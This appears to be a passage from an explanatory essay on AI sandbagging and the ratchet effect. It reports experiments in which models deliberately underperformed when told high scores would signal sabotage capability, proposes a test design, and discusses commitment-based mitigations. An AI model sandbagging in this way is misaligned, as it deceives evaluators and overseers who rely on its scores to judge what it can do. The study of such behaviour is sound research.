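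*Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model a reason to sandbag without ordering it to. It added a note to ordinary data-analysis questions, stating that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. The rate rose to 96% after the model was trained on synthetic documents describing bad consequences of high scores. Models can evidently respond to a penalty for success, but the penalty in this experiment was explicit and much more serious than a harder task.

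The evidence for sandbagging is weaker when models lack such a strong incentive. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* found that models gave less detailed answers when a prompt implied that the user had bad intentions, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and may not have been sandbagging. Since models often fall short of their abilities even when a prompt encourages them, a disappointing score is not good evidence that a model is sandbagging.

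Researchers could test directly for a ratchet effect by giving agents the same series of tasks and telling some that the targets were fixed and others that each success would raise the next target. A lower score in the second group on the first task, when the work was still identical, would be evidence of the effect. A third group, told that its work ended after the first task, would show whether the agents were thinking about later targets.

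Developers can avoid much of the risk by setting later targets in advance or basing them on independent measurements of difficulty instead of the agent's latest score. Economists see the underlying problem as one of commitment, because whoever sets the targets is tempted to break a promise not to raise them. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) argues that dealing with many agents at once can help, because breaking the promise to one would discourage the others from revealing what they can do. This would work for AI agents only if they could learn how the developer had treated earlier agents.
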